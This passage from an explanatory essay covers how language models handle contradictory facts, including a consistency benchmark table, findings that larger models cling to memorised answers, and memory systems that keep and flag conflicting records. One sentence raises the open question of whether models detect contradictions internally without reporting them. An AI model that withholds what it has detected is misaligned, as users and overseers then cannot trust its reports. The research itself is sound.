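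Teaching models to reverse facts may also create new chances for inconsistency. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked inside models that had learned to do this by filling in hidden words. The models seemed to store the two directions of a fact as separate entries. If so, correcting one direction later could leave the other unchanged.

More recent models are quite consistent when a question contains all the information needed to answer it. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions and reworded each in four ways, for example by adding a double negative. The table shows how often models answered the original question correctly and how often they got all five versions right.

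| Model | Original question | All five versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Some of the gap arises because all five answers must be right. If GPT-5.4 had an independent 98.9 percent chance of answering each version correctly, it would get all five right 94.6 percent of the time. The full model was much more consistent than the mini model, but extra reasoning improved the mini model by nearly as much. Extra reasoning didn't raise GPT-5.4's overall score because the model too often replied that it couldn't determine the answer for statements with words like "all" and "some". Without that category, its consistency rose from 85.7 to 97.7 percent.

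Gu and Chen ran these tests in April 2026, before the strongest current models came out. The tests also measure whether a model understands equivalent wordings, which is easier than finding a conflict between facts it learned years apart. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, a benchmark from November 2026, still lists as future work whether contradiction detection improves with scale in the largest models. It also leaves open whether models sometimes detect a contradiction internally but don't report it.

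Scale may make some conflicts harder to correct. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared 31 models on questions where the prompt contradicted what they had memorised. Larger models tended to stick to the memorised answer more often, though this varied between model families. This protects them against false claims in a prompt but also makes them less likely to use a genuine update.

### Contradictions worth keeping

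Statements that seem to contradict each other can both be true, as with the pharmacy that stays open late only on Thursdays. *MemConflict* (2026) distinguishes real factual conflicts from changes over time and from statements that hold only under certain conditions. Even the three statements about Ana might need only a note that the shop opened specially last Monday.

When sources really disagree, choosing between them too early can throw away evidence. Suppose a wedding is equally likely to be on the 14th or the 21st. One guest, who is right 80 percent of the time, says the 14th. Another, who is right 70 percent of the time, says the 21st. If the guests' errors are independent, the chance that the wedding is on the 14th is 63 percent. A third guest, also right 70 percent of the time, then says the 21st. A system that kept both earlier reports would now give the 21st a 58 percent chance.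 A system that had deleted the second guest's report overnight would still give the 14th a 63 percent chance.

Marking a conflict is therefore often better than resolving it. MindMemOS updates or links records instead of archiving them when it is unclear whether they concern the same person or which came first. Memanto lets an agent keep both versions and flag them for a person to review. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) tests whether systems can withhold an answer when a user's records disagree. Zou's model, which let false details override correct ones, might have done better if its notes had kept both versions and their sources.

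Keeping both versions helps only if the system later uses them well. *Use and Disuse* (2026) reports that some of its system's failures occurred because consolidation had lost an update. In others, the system had kept the relevant evidence but still chose the obsolete value.
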